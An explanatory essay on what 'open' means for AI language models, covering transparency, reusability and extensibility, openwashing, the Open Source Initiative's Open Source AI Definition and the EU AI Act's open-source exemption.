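# Openness in AI models: transparency, reusability and extensibility

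## What a language model release contains, and what "open" meant in software and science

A language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to follow a given text. Products such as ChatGPT use that ability to answer questions, write code and summarise documents. Developers keep some models on their own computers and sell access to them. They publish others, wholly or in part, for anyone to download, and people tend to call these models "open". One developer may publish only a large file of numbers, while another also publishes the training text, the programs and dozens of intermediate versions. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West distinguish three things people mean by "open": that outsiders can inspect a model (transparency), run it (reusability) or build on it (extensibility). A release may allow some of these and not others.

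### From raw text to a finished service

Work on a model starts with text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this stage in unusual detail for a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots by Common Crawl, an organisation that regularly copies much of the public web. Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, under 4% of the original. The team then sorted the remainder by topic and quality, dropped some of the worst and repeated some of the best up to seven times. A developer who names Common Crawl as a source therefore discloses rather little, because readers still do not know which pages were used or how they were processed. *What Carries Forward?*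 (Islam and Zaman, 2026) makes the same point.

Pretraining comes next. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the actual next token gets a higher probability. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, where xₜ is the actual token at position t. The weights set the strength of the connections between the network's simple computing units. Together with the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), they determine what the model computes. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus held about 5.9 trillion tokens. Two shorter stages followed, the first on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics and code, the second on long documents. During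 training, the team saved checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment.

A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, so developers use post-training to teach it to answer. Olmo 3 was trained first to imitate example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. The reward can come from people's stated preferences or, for tasks like arithmetic and coding, from a program that checks the result. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers increasingly use synthetic (algorithm-generated) data to reduce the human labour in post-training.

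Running a model's weights requires inference code, the program that loads them and carries out the calculation. Most companies build a service around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Such a service usually has a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places before each conversation, and it may have filters that block harmful requests or answers. A test of the service covers all these parts together. People who download the weights get the model without the operator's prompt and filters, and have to supply their own.

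### Drawing the next token

The direct output of a language model is a list of probabilities, one for each token in its vocabulary. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of Swiss models with a text vocabulary of 131,072 tokens. In a step called sampling, the inference code draws one token at random according to the probabilities. It then adds that token to the text and runs the model again for the next one. A paragraph-long answer takes a hundred or more draws, each conditional on the ones before, so one different token early on can change the rest of the text.

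A setting called temperature changes how adventurous the draw is. The model first gives each token i a score zᵢ, and the inference code converts scores to probabilities by the rule

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At T = 0.5 they are about 87, 12 and 2 per cent, and as T approaches zero the top token wins every time. So the same weights and the same question can produce different answers on different occasions, and part of what a user sees depends on settings that are no part of the weights. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can choose the temperature and fix the starting point of the random-number generator. A customer of a hosted service can change only what the operator exposes.

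### Who normally holds which part

Developers commonly provide language models in three ways. Users can access a closed model only through an interface to the developer's computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer withholds other parts. A fully open release adds the training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, all under open licences.

| Part | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open release |
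|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and filtering recipe | Developer | Developer | Public |
| Training code | Developer | Developer | Public |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Developer | Usually developer | Public |
| Post-training examples and preferences | Developer | Usually developer | Public |
| Final weights | Developer | Public | Public |
| Inference code | Developer | Usually public | Public |
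| System prompt and filters | Operator of the service | Whoever runs the model | Whoever runs the model |

The strongest openly released models typically belong in the middle column, with weights but no data, code or recipes, as Xu and colleagues observe. Fully open models are becoming rarer as development grows more expensive. Islam and Zaman checked the public documents of 41 releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining. None of the 27 open-weight releases met the criterion for access to training code or included enough information about the data for others to replicate it. All 14 releases in the more open group met both criteria, but Islam and Zaman had sorted the releases partly on those grounds, so this gap is expected. Disclosure within the open-weight group is more informative. Developers gave the size of the training corpus for 23 of the 27 releases, but adequately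 explained how they had acquired it for only five.

Full releases exist for some large models. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss team published weights, intermediate checkpoints, data preparation pipelines, training and evaluation code, and the mixture of examples and preference pairs from post-training. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a similar release of a model with 16 billion weights, including checkpoints from every major training stage.

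### The software tradition

Programmers write software as source code, text that a trained person can read. A compiler translates the source into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. A company can sell the binary and keep the source secret. Its customers can then use the program but can hardly find out how it works, let alone repair it. Richard Stallman started the free software movement in the 1980s in opposition to this arrangement.

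The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* sets out four freedoms that every user must have: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. A licence that forbids commercial use fails the test because the user, not the developer, decides the purpose for which the program is run. "Open source", a term defined in 1998, rests on a different philosophy, but the GNU Project says nearly all open-source programs are also free. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the open-source definition, now words the freedoms as use, study, modify and share.

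Two of the GNU Project's four software freedoms require access to source code, which the project defines as "the preferred form of the program for making changes in". Deliberately scrambled code does not qualify, even if it compiles. This definition matters for AI because it does not tie "source" to any particular kind of file.

Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the licences granting these freedoms assume a known procedure for turning source into binary, so that a person who reads the source learns about the program that runs. Even in ordinary software, this takes some upkeep. Projects such as Debian, a free operating system, have worked for years on reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical binary and can therefore detect tampering.

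### The scientific tradition

Scientists came to openness for a different reason, the need to check one another's claims. The member states of UNESCO (2021) adopted a Recommendation on Open Science, which holds that scientific knowledge should be "openly available, accessible and reusable for everyone" and that the processes that create and evaluate it should be open as well. Its definition of open research data includes raw and processed data, analysis code and workflows. Where source code is part of a research process, the Recommendation adds, reuse and replication generally also require open data and a specification of the computing environment, a point that applies closely to language models.

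In open science, access should be "as open as possible", but UNESCO accepts proportionate restrictions on grounds such as privacy, national security, intellectual property and the protection of indigenous knowledge. Where data cannot be public, selected users may still get access under set criteria. The four software freedoms have no such exceptions, which is one reason people from the software and science traditions misunderstand each other when they discuss training data that contain personal information.

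*Beyond the Binary* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "open source". In science it has meant full transparency of code, data and methods, while in software it has also meant standard licences that permit redistribution and modification. A laboratory could publish everything about a model but forbid commercial use. That would satisfy most colleagues who wanted to check the work, but the model would not qualify as free software. If a company released only the weights, under a very permissive licence, businesses could run the model freely, but scientists would learn almost nothing about how it was made.

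### Are weights source code or a compiled program?

Software's vocabulary of openness is hard to apply to AI models, partly because a model has no single "source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that "source" could refer to the training code or the inference code, and that a developer can share either one without the other, or without the weights and data.

At first sight, model weights resemble a software binary. An automatic process produces them, and people can run them but not read them. Hatta concludes that inspecting a very large model by reading its weights is hopeless. Researchers can probe weights with experiments, but that is closer to studying an organism than to reading a program. A table in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) pairs open-weight models with proprietary desktop software, which customers can install but whose source code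 they never see. The security specialist Bruce Schneier goes further in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, arguing that a neural network's training data is its source code.

Training a model costs far more than compiling a program. A contributor to an Open Source Initiative forum thread, *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, imagined that every binary of PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, vanished overnight. Anyone with the source could recompile it at once. If every copy of the weights of Llama, Meta's family of models, vanished, outsiders could not rebuild them without the data and the code. Even with both, rebuilding them would be expensive. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. The figure includes repeated post-training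 runs to find good settings, but not the development of the recipe, which the team had done on smaller models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Hatta also finds that even complete disclosure of the ingredients does not guarantee identical weights, because random draws, software versions and the type of processor affect the result.

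There is also a reasonable argument that weights count as source code, if source code is whatever form a developer prefers to change. Hardly anyone modifies a program by editing its binary, but people routinely modify models by starting from the weights. They fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new and usually smaller data, and they don't need the original corpus to do so. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), developers disagreed about this at the 2024 Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness in AI. Some regarded training as the equivalent of compilation, while others answered that one can retrain or fine-tune a model without its original dataset.

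Teams that hold every part of a model have worked in both ways, which suggests that both camps are partly right. The Apertus team had all of its own data and code and could have started again, but it made version 1.5 by training the version 1.0 weights on 2 to 4 trillion more tokens. The Olmo 3 developers did start again, and built new datasets for every stage. The preferred form depends on the change. Weights are the more convenient starting point for teaching a model a new skill or tone. But finding out whether a model would be safer without any text from Reddit, an example from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, requires removing that text and training again, which can't be done with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in terms of the freedoms,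 saying that users of open weights can run and adapt a model but cannot fully study it and can modify it only within limits.

The dispute over the preferred form matters little in the scientific tradition. A researcher who suspects that a model's training data contained exam questions wants to search that data, whether or not a programmer would edit it.

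## The distinction between transparency, reusability and extensibility

The terms transparency, reusability and extensibility come from *Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023), a paper about corporate power. It asks why large technology companies were lobbying for open-source exemptions from the European Union's AI Act when, by the companies' own logic, open AI should threaten them. To answer that, Widder, Whittaker and West first had to work out what people meant by "open".

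### The definitions of 2023 and 2024

The working paper defines transparency as "the ability to access and vet source code, documentation and data". Reusability is third parties' ability and licence to reuse source code or data. Extensibility is the ability to build on existing off-the-shelf models, "tuning" them for a particular purpose.

Vetting a model requires more than a download link, because a reader has to be able to check what the developer disclosed. Reuse has to be both legally permitted and practically possible, and a release can meet one condition without the other. Taken literally, the definitions apply reusability to code and data and extensibility to models, so they don't cover somebody who downloads a model and runs it unchanged. Widder and colleagues are unlikely to have intended this, because they later treat the cost of running large models as a barrier to reuse. The simplest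 fix is to count running and sharing the weights as reuse, and training them further as extension.

In 2023, people called both Llama 2 and GPT-Neo open, although the models differed in their licences and in how much their developers disclosed about training. Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 as a free download, but under its own licence, which the Open Source Initiative does not recognise, and it disclosed little about the training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released GPT-Neo under the long-established MIT licence, with the weights and detailed information about training. It trained the model on the Pile, a public dataset it had built.

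*Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in *Nature* in 2024, is a later version of the argument. It keeps the three senses but calls them "affordances" rather than "attributes", and it states what openness can provide alongside what it cannot. Openness at its fullest allows "some forms of oversight", a modest claim for transparency, and experimentation on top of existing models, which is extensibility without the means to create a new model. The working paper had made the same reservations, but mostly apart from its definitions. It warned that code and documentation do not reveal exactly how a model will perform, that running large models at scale is expensive, and that fine-tuning a model differs from building one from scratch, when the developer makes the decisions that shape it most. Both versions conclude that openness alone does not reduce large companies'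 control over AI.

The small change from "attribute" to "affordance" is useful because an attribute belongs to the release and could be read off a list of files, whereas an affordance is what the release allows a particular person to do. *When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) gives the example of weights under a licence that permits modification, where fine-tuning takes more computing power than most people can get. A university with a large cluster can extend that model and a schoolteacher cannot, although both have the same files and the same rights. Calling a model extensible is therefore a claim about what particular people can do with it, even if the speaker doesn't mention them.

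### Four releases that pull the senses apart

The distinction would be of little use if the three senses always came together. Four real releases show that they do not.

The French company Mistral published Mixtral under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone run, change and redistribute the model. Volunteers who tested the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition 1.0* nevertheless found that Mixtral failed to meet it. Models failed because of incompatible legal terms, missing components or both. The Initiative approves Apache 2.0, so Mixtral must have failed because of missing components. OpenAI later chose the same licence for its gpt-oss models (Linåker, Osborne et al., *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025) and, like Mistral, withheld the training data. In the terms of *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), users of such models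 get the finished artefact and not the blueprint. They can reuse and extend the models, but they can check very little about how the models were made.

GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, offers limited extensibility and almost no transparency or reusability. OpenAI had declined to describe the architecture, size, dataset or training method of its predecessor, GPT-4, and it disclosed little more about GPT-4o. From August 2024, paying developers could fine-tune GPT-4o through an API, an interface to a model that stays on someone else's computers. They uploaded example conversations, OpenAI trained the model on its own machines, and the developers then sent questions to the altered model. This meets the 2023 definition of extensibility. But the developers never held the weights, so they could not run the altered model elsewhere, give it to a colleague or keep it if OpenAI withdrew the service. Widder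 and colleagues observe that some products sold as "open" offer little more than an API, and that many people doubt whether the word should apply to them.

BigScience, a research collaboration of more than 1,000 people, trained BLOOM on 498 datasets and published a great deal about how it did so. However, BLOOM's licence forbids a list of uses that the collaboration considered harmful. The Open Source Initiative judged that BLOOM would probably meet its definition of open source AI if the legal terms changed. Mixtral, by contrast, falls short of that definition because its developer disclosed too little. A ban on all commercial use would restrict reuse as BLOOM's licence does, but it would affect more people.

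The Allen Institute's OLMo passed the Initiative's test and is transparent, reusable and extensible. EleutherAI's Pythia also passed, although a contributor to the forum thread *Report on working group recommendations* pointed out that its published training dataset contains texts that are not under open licences. Anyone can inspect those texts, but not everyone may have the right to republish them. A component of a release that most people would call fully open can therefore be transparent without being fully reusable.

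| Release | Transparency | Reusability | Extensibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral: permissive licence, data withheld | Low | High | High |
| GPT-4o: fine-tuning through an API | Very low | None beyond the hosted service | Limited, on OpenAI's terms |
| BLOOM: extensive disclosure, restrictive licence | High | Limited to permitted purposes | Limited to permitted purposes |
| OLMo: fully open release | High | High | High |

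### Is extensibility only a kind of reuse?

Reusability and extensibility have the same entry in three of the four rows, which suggests they may be the same property. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2025), which compares how scholars in many disciplines use the word "open", treats them as one. Its category of reuse covers use "with or without modification", so it includes extension.

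Reusability and extensibility are nearly the same for downloadable models. The Apache 2.0 license grants the rights to both run and change a model. A user who has the weights and enough hardware needs nothing further from the developer to fine-tune them.

GPT-4o is the main counterexample, because its customers could extend the model without possessing it. A developer could also do the opposite and let people copy a model but forbid them to distribute altered versions, as some licences for texts and photographs already do. Paris and colleagues also mention research on "self-destructing" models, whose developers try to make the weights resist further training for harmful purposes. If this worked, anyone could run such a model, but they could extend it only in ways that its developers had not blocked.

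Reusing a model and extending it also raise different concerns. Someone who only runs a model needs a suitable licence and computer, while someone who builds on it inherits the original developer's choices about data and training, often without being able to find out what they were. Extensibility seems to be a kind of reuse in most licences, though it arguably still deserves its own name.

### How the senses map onto the four freedoms

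The free software tradition divides openness differently, into the freedoms to use, study, modify and share software. The definition that the Open Source Initiative adopted in October 2024 applies these freedoms to AI. Transparency corresponds roughly to the freedom to study, extensibility to the freedom to modify, and reusability to the freedoms to use and share, though the match is poor in several respects.

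People need to know less about a model to modify it than to study it. While drafting its definition, the Initiative asked four working groups to vote on which components each freedom requires. *Report from BLOOM working group* lists nine participants. The training data got five votes as a requirement for studying BLOOM, three for modifying it, two for using it and one for sharing it. The gap between study and modification was wider for the research paper, which got five votes for study and one for modification. The training code and the weights each got five votes for study and five for modification.

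These numbers are very small and reflect opinions rather than attempts to modify a model. But the organiser found similar patterns in all four groups, and they match how people commonly fine-tune models. The Initiative also concluded that training data is important for studying a model but is not necessarily what practitioners use to modify one.

The Initiative's definition promises all four freedoms but makes them depend on access to "the preferred form to make modifications". If modifying a model requires fewer components than studying it, the components needed to modify it may not be enough to understand it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that studying a model plausibly involves understanding its training data or procedures.

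The freedom to use also fits reusability badly because it is only a permission, and a person who holds every freedom in the list may still lack the hardware to run the model. The 2023 definition of reusability requires ability as well as licensing. Running a model for oneself and running it for thousands of strangers are both "use", but the second costs much more. Stanford's Alpaca, a small model based on Meta's first Llama, was well known for running on a single laptop, but the Stanford team took down its public chatbot because it cost too much to keep running and made things up.

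The same ambiguity may explain why BLOOM's weights received only one vote as a requirement for using the model, although nobody can run it without them. Some participants may have been thinking of a hosted service, where the weights are on someone else's computer.

Extensibility can amount to much less than the freedom to modify. Customers who fine-tuned GPT-4o did so with OpenAI's permission and for purposes that OpenAI allowed, whereas the freedom to modify covers any purpose. A release must also meet all the freedoms to count as Open Source AI, whereas transparency, reusability and extensibility come in degrees and have no minimum threshold. These three senses are therefore better suited to describing a release than to certifying it.

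### What the scheme leaves out

All three senses of openness concern what outsiders can do with a finished model, not who decides what to make. According to Linåker and colleagues, the developers of most open language models build them with little outside collaboration before release. BigScience, by contrast, had contributors from 66 countries and 250 organisations, and a newer project called Marin has conducted its research and development in public from the first day. A company could train a model in secret and then publish the same kinds of files under the same licence as Marin, and the two releases would be equally transparent, reusable and extensible.

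Widder and colleagues remark that OpenAI, even when it was founded as a non-profit that promised to share its research, did not offer open governance or democratic contributions. But they did not include participation in their definitions, and neither do most others. Paris and colleagues find that people who write about open AI usually present collaboration as a benefit of openness rather than part of its meaning. Leaving participation out has some merit, because a user who wants to know whether she may run a model does not need to know who took part in decisions about it. But it also means that a model can be as transparent, reusable and extensible as possible without being developed or governed democratically.

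The labour behind the data is a harder case. People label training examples, rank a model's answers and read violent or abusive text so that the model will learn not to produce it. OpenAI hired workers in Kenya for some of this through the outsourcing firm Sama, at low wages and without meaningful support. The public learned of it from journalists and the workers themselves. Companies publish little about such work, and Widder and colleagues note that critics seldom count this as a form of closedness. Transparency could be extended to cover it, since a developer's documentation might record who did the work, where and for how much. That would help researchers and trade unions, but it would not by itself raise wages.

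Some people whose language data is used to train models do not want everyone to be able to reuse it. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, argues that many indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, and that giving away their data would expose them to a digital form of colonisation. It shares its data under a licence based on guardianship instead. By the three senses of openness, this data is less open than the Pile, but that does not mean Te Hiku Media ought to change its licence.

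Rights and files also don't guarantee that the intended users will benefit. Paris and Rismani imagine an organisation that publishes the weights, code and training data of a model for a minority dialect, under licences that let anyone do anything with them. Even then, several plausible obstacles remain. The dialect's speakers might not know that "open source" means they can change the model, and they might have no way to remove their own texts from the dataset. Schools and local authorities might adapt the model once but be unable to maintain it without the organisation's help.

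### Openwashing

Critics use "openwashing" to describe calling a product open while withholding what people expect from that word, but they differ on what people should expect. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) applies the term to actors who market a system as open while withholding components that others need to scrutinise or reuse it. Linåker and colleagues apply it to developers who call a model "open source" although its licence is restrictive. The first usage would count against Mixtral, which is missing components, and the second against BLOOM, which has a restrictive licence. A charge of openwashing is hard to assess until the critic explains which sense of "open" the developer has failed to honour.

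The three senses also help explain openwashing. A developer truthfully describes a model as open in one sense, and the audience assumes it is open in another. Meta could truthfully say that Llama 2 was available to download and build on. But when it called the model "open source", people who knew the term from software might reasonably have assumed that outsiders could also inspect how Meta had made it, which they could not.

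The lobbying over the AI Act shows how developers can benefit from this. LAION, a non-profit that publishes AI datasets and models, argued in an open letter that open-source AI promotes safety because researchers and authorities can audit it. Widder and colleagues generally agreed, but were puzzled that people used this argument to oppose rules requiring risk assessments and documentation, since an audit would need much the same material. A company that releases only weights and then cites auditing as a safety benefit is claiming an advantage of transparency for a model that is only reusable and extensible. The open-source label can also have legal value. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* notes that the Act may exempt models with an open-source licence from some of its reporting and oversight rules.

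*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examined r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running language models on one's own computer. Its members knew that many "open" releases lacked training data, code or an unrestricted licence, and they argued about it. They also accepted that they could never afford to retrain a large model, so the missing parts would have been of little practical use to most of them. They wanted reusability and extensibility, and they mostly got both. The study calls for more precise accusations of openwashing. This seems right, because the claim that Llama 2 is extensible but not transparent can be checked against what Meta published, while whether it is "really" open depends on a definition, and Paris and colleagues point out that there is no consensus on one.

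A label can also mislead about reusability alone. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset to a model and the model to an application. Many of the datasets and models were tagged with a permissive licence, which means that users are supposed to be free to reuse them. But only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models with such a tag included both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. Without these, people who build on the material may struggle to show that they have complied with its terms. "Washing" suggests an intention to deceive, which an audit of files cannot establish. Because the omissions are so widespread, carelessness is probably the more common explanation.

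## Definitions that a model passes or fails

A regulator who may waive a duty for open-source models has to decide whether a particular model qualifies, and definitions that treat openness as a matter of degree do not settle that. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0 and the European Union's AI Act each set conditions that a model either meets or fails, and a model can meet either set without meeting the other. The AI Act exempts developers whose models meet its conditions for openness from some duties.

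The Initiative wrote its definition partly because of the Act. According to Joomla Community Magazine's *The Future of Open Source AI*, the Initiative's staff said at a meeting in February 2025 that the Act exempts open-source AI without defining it precisely. One of them recalled an adviser to a member of the European Parliament asking in Brussels what open-source AI was.

### The Open Source AI Definition, clause by clause

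The Open Source Initiative applies the four software freedoms, including use for any purpose, to a complete AI system and to its individual elements. Without this rule, a developer could publish only the weights under a permissive licence and call them "open source weights". The Initiative reserves that phrase for weights released with the code and data information used to produce them.

The freedoms depend on access to the preferred form for making modifications, a phrase the definition adapts from the rules for open-source software. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear idea what that form was for AI when the drafting began. Under the definition, it consists of code, parameters and data information, and a release must include all three.

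Developers must publish the complete source code for training and running the system, in enough detail to specify how they processed and filtered the data. The examples include training settings, test code and the programs used to search for good settings. All of this needs a licence that the Initiative has approved. Open-source software never had to come with an open compiler, but the Initiative argues that training code is different because it isn't standardised the way compilers are.

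For parameters, meaning the weights and any other configuration settings, the definition refers to approved "terms" rather than licences. It is still unclear whether copyright protects weights, and if it does not, there may be nothing to license. Developers must state explicitly that the parameters are freely available, and may require people who publish modified versions to use the same terms. The definition lists intermediate checkpoints only among the things that the parameters "might include". A developer who publishes just the final weights can therefore probably meet the parameters requirement, so a model can be Open Source AI without being a fully open release.

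The most disputed part is data information, which must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". At a minimum, developers must describe all the training data, including data they cannot share, and explain where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that third parties can supply, including for a fee, and say where to get it. The definition does not specify how similar two systems must be to count as "substantially equivalent", or who decides. The only direct test would be to retrain the model, which few outsiders can afford.

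Read literally, these clauses never require a developer to release any data. The Initiative's explanations are less consistent. In its FAQ, it says that open training data "must be shared" and counts all legally shareable data as part of the preferred form. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) asks for the complete training data, or for detailed information where distribution isn't possible. In September 2026 the Initiative wrote that Open Source AI comes with "either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was built". A developer who thoroughly describes a dataset but doesn't publish it, even though it could lawfully do so, would therefore meet the definition as written but not as the Initiative has sometimes explained it.

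Volunteers who tested models against the definition passed OLMo, Pythia, Google's T5, and two models from the research group LLM360, Amber and CrystalCoder. They failed Microsoft's Phi-2, X's Grok and Meta's Llama 2. The Initiative calls these results a learning exercise and says that it will validate legal documents but not individual systems. Nobody else certifies models either, so developers apply the test to themselves, and anyone who disagrees has to argue the point in public. Even so, Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, described open source as a gate and not a spectrum. Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have different kinds of licence, but both qualify as open source.

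### The dispute over training data

The Initiative argues that people usually modify a finished model by changing its weights, not its data. It therefore rejects Schneier's view that training data is source code. A language model acquires its behaviour in training, unlike the Linux kernel, which people wrote.

The law is the other main obstacle. Patients may agree to let developers train a medical model on their records but not publish the records. EU copyright law allows developers to train on protected works under certain conditions, but that permission does not cover redistributing them. National rules also differ. Italy claims rights over Michelangelo's *David*, so a developer who lawfully holds a picture of it in one country may be unable to promise users in another that they can lawfully hold it too. Since any very large dataset contains some copyrighted material, the Initiative does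 not want a model to lose its open-source status each time such material is found.

The Initiative argues that a definition requiring all the data would limit Open Source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data, while proprietary developers could train on anything the law allows. It compares its approach to reproducible builds in software, which the open-source definition makes possible but does not require. All Things Open, an open-source conference and publisher, also cites the GNU licence's similar wording about the preferred form, but that wording does not show that a description of the data is enough.

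Critics answer that modification is only one of the four freedoms. In the forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a contributor points out that the Initiative promises the freedom to study a system and calls data essential for doing so, and therefore ought to require the data. It is hard to see how the Initiative can meet this objection without changing the definition. The contributor also disputes that outsiders can build on a system with "the same information as the original developers", because outsiders get a description of the data the developers had, not the data itself.

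Another thread is titled *[bug] OSAID RC1 still mentions the freedom to study*, a complaint that the drafters might as well delete that freedom if outsiders can't have the data. One participant believed that the Initiative's board feared an "empty set", a definition so strict that no system could meet it. That fear seems exaggerated, because the Initiative itself reported in 2025 that the Allen Institute was developing OLMo models entirely on open datasets. Still, a strict rule would probably exclude most medical models.

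How much the dispute matters depends on the data, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a model saw certain exam questions in training. The Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes. A critic interviewed for ITPro's *New definition of open source AI is “flawed”, experts say* objected in particular to two of them, "obtainable" and "unshareable".

| Class of data | What developers must provide, by the Initiative's account | Can the researcher search it? |
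|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | The data | Yes |
| Public: anyone may inspect it while it stays available | Full details of where to find it | Yes, until pages change or disappear |
| Obtainable: third parties supply it, perhaps for a fee | Full details of where to get it | Yes, if the researcher can pay |
| Unshareable: medical records, for example | A detailed description | No |

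The Initiative's most persuasive examples, such as patients' records, belong in the last row. But most of a general language model's training text comes from the web, and much of that belongs in the second row. For such a model, outsiders get a list of sources under the definition that becomes less useful every year. The Initiative acknowledges that public data can degrade and hopes communities will develop ways to preserve it.

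The Initiative mainly wants to protect extensibility and reusability, so that anyone can lawfully run, adapt and share a model, even in fields where the data must stay private. It also secures some transparency, since the filtering code and a complete description of the data give outsiders far more information than most developers provide. The critics want full transparency, meaning that outsiders can check the description against the data. The Initiative suggests that dissatisfied users could remove the unshareable data and retrain on the rest. That would produce a more transparent model but leave the questions about the original unanswered.

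Some practitioners already use the stricter rule. In the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for models that come with training data and code. Lambert cites Nvidia's Nemotron models as an intermediate case because Nvidia releases much of their data but not all. Under the Initiative's text, a good enough description of the missing data could substitute for releasing it.

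A year after the definition's release, Amanda Brock, who leads the industry body OpenUK, and Bruce Perens, who drafted the original open-source definition for software, also remained unconvinced (FOSS Force, 2025). Critics had complained about the missing data requirement, but also that "open source" cannot apply to AI at all and that stretching the term would make it useless. Others think the definition is too strict, because no major commercial release met it. Meta maintains that there is no single definition of open-source AI.

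### Where the revision stands

At the February 2025 meeting, the Initiative described version 1.0 as a "conversation starter" and planned to update it by the fourth quarter of 2026. In autumn 2025, All Things Open's conference session *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025) was to include news of recommendations to the Initiative's board for an updated version.

The Open Source Initiative's plans in 2026 were more tentative. *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes a two-year programme with Duke University, whose workshops will include "an exploration of potential updates or revisions" to the definition. After gathering feedback, the Initiative had decided it needed a programme broader than the definition. Google and Amazon's cloud business are among the sponsors, and both develop models, so they have an interest in which models qualify as open source.

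The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to small discussions in Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. The discussions followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. On 10 November the Initiative reported that it had hosted the first of the series. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition was still current, and a revision by the end of the year looked unlikely.

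### The European Union's test

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Providers, the companies or institutions that put these models on the EU market, must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform businesses that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training content.

The Act relaxes these rules for free and open-source models. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the architecture and how to use the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these conditions. CADE's summary, *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose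 AI models*, says that providers must also not monetise the model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The guidelines may also change. *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, compares the draft with the final version and finds that the Commission had already shifted its position on several points.

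The rule on monetisation departs from the software tradition, which has always allowed free software to be sold. The Act's preamble counts charging a price as monetisation, along with some paid technical support and some uses of personal data. A company that published a model with all its data and code could still lose the exemption by charging for copies.

| Duty | Closed model | Model that meets the open-source conditions | Open-source model with systemic risk |
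|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for businesses that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks | Only for models with systemic risk | No | Yes |

The Act still requires a copyright policy and a training summary from open providers because, according to its preamble, an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. That is sensible, but the same reasoning casts doubt on the rest of the exemption. Open providers may skip documenting the training method, computing power and energy they used, and nobody can determine these from the weights either. The Open Source Initiative points out that people who build on a model need information about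 its data to assess bias, copyright problems and the risk of tampering. The Act thus rewards developers who make a model reusable and extensible by requiring less transparency from them.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of these models must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. Publishing the weights does not reduce these risks, and it makes a model practically impossible to recall.

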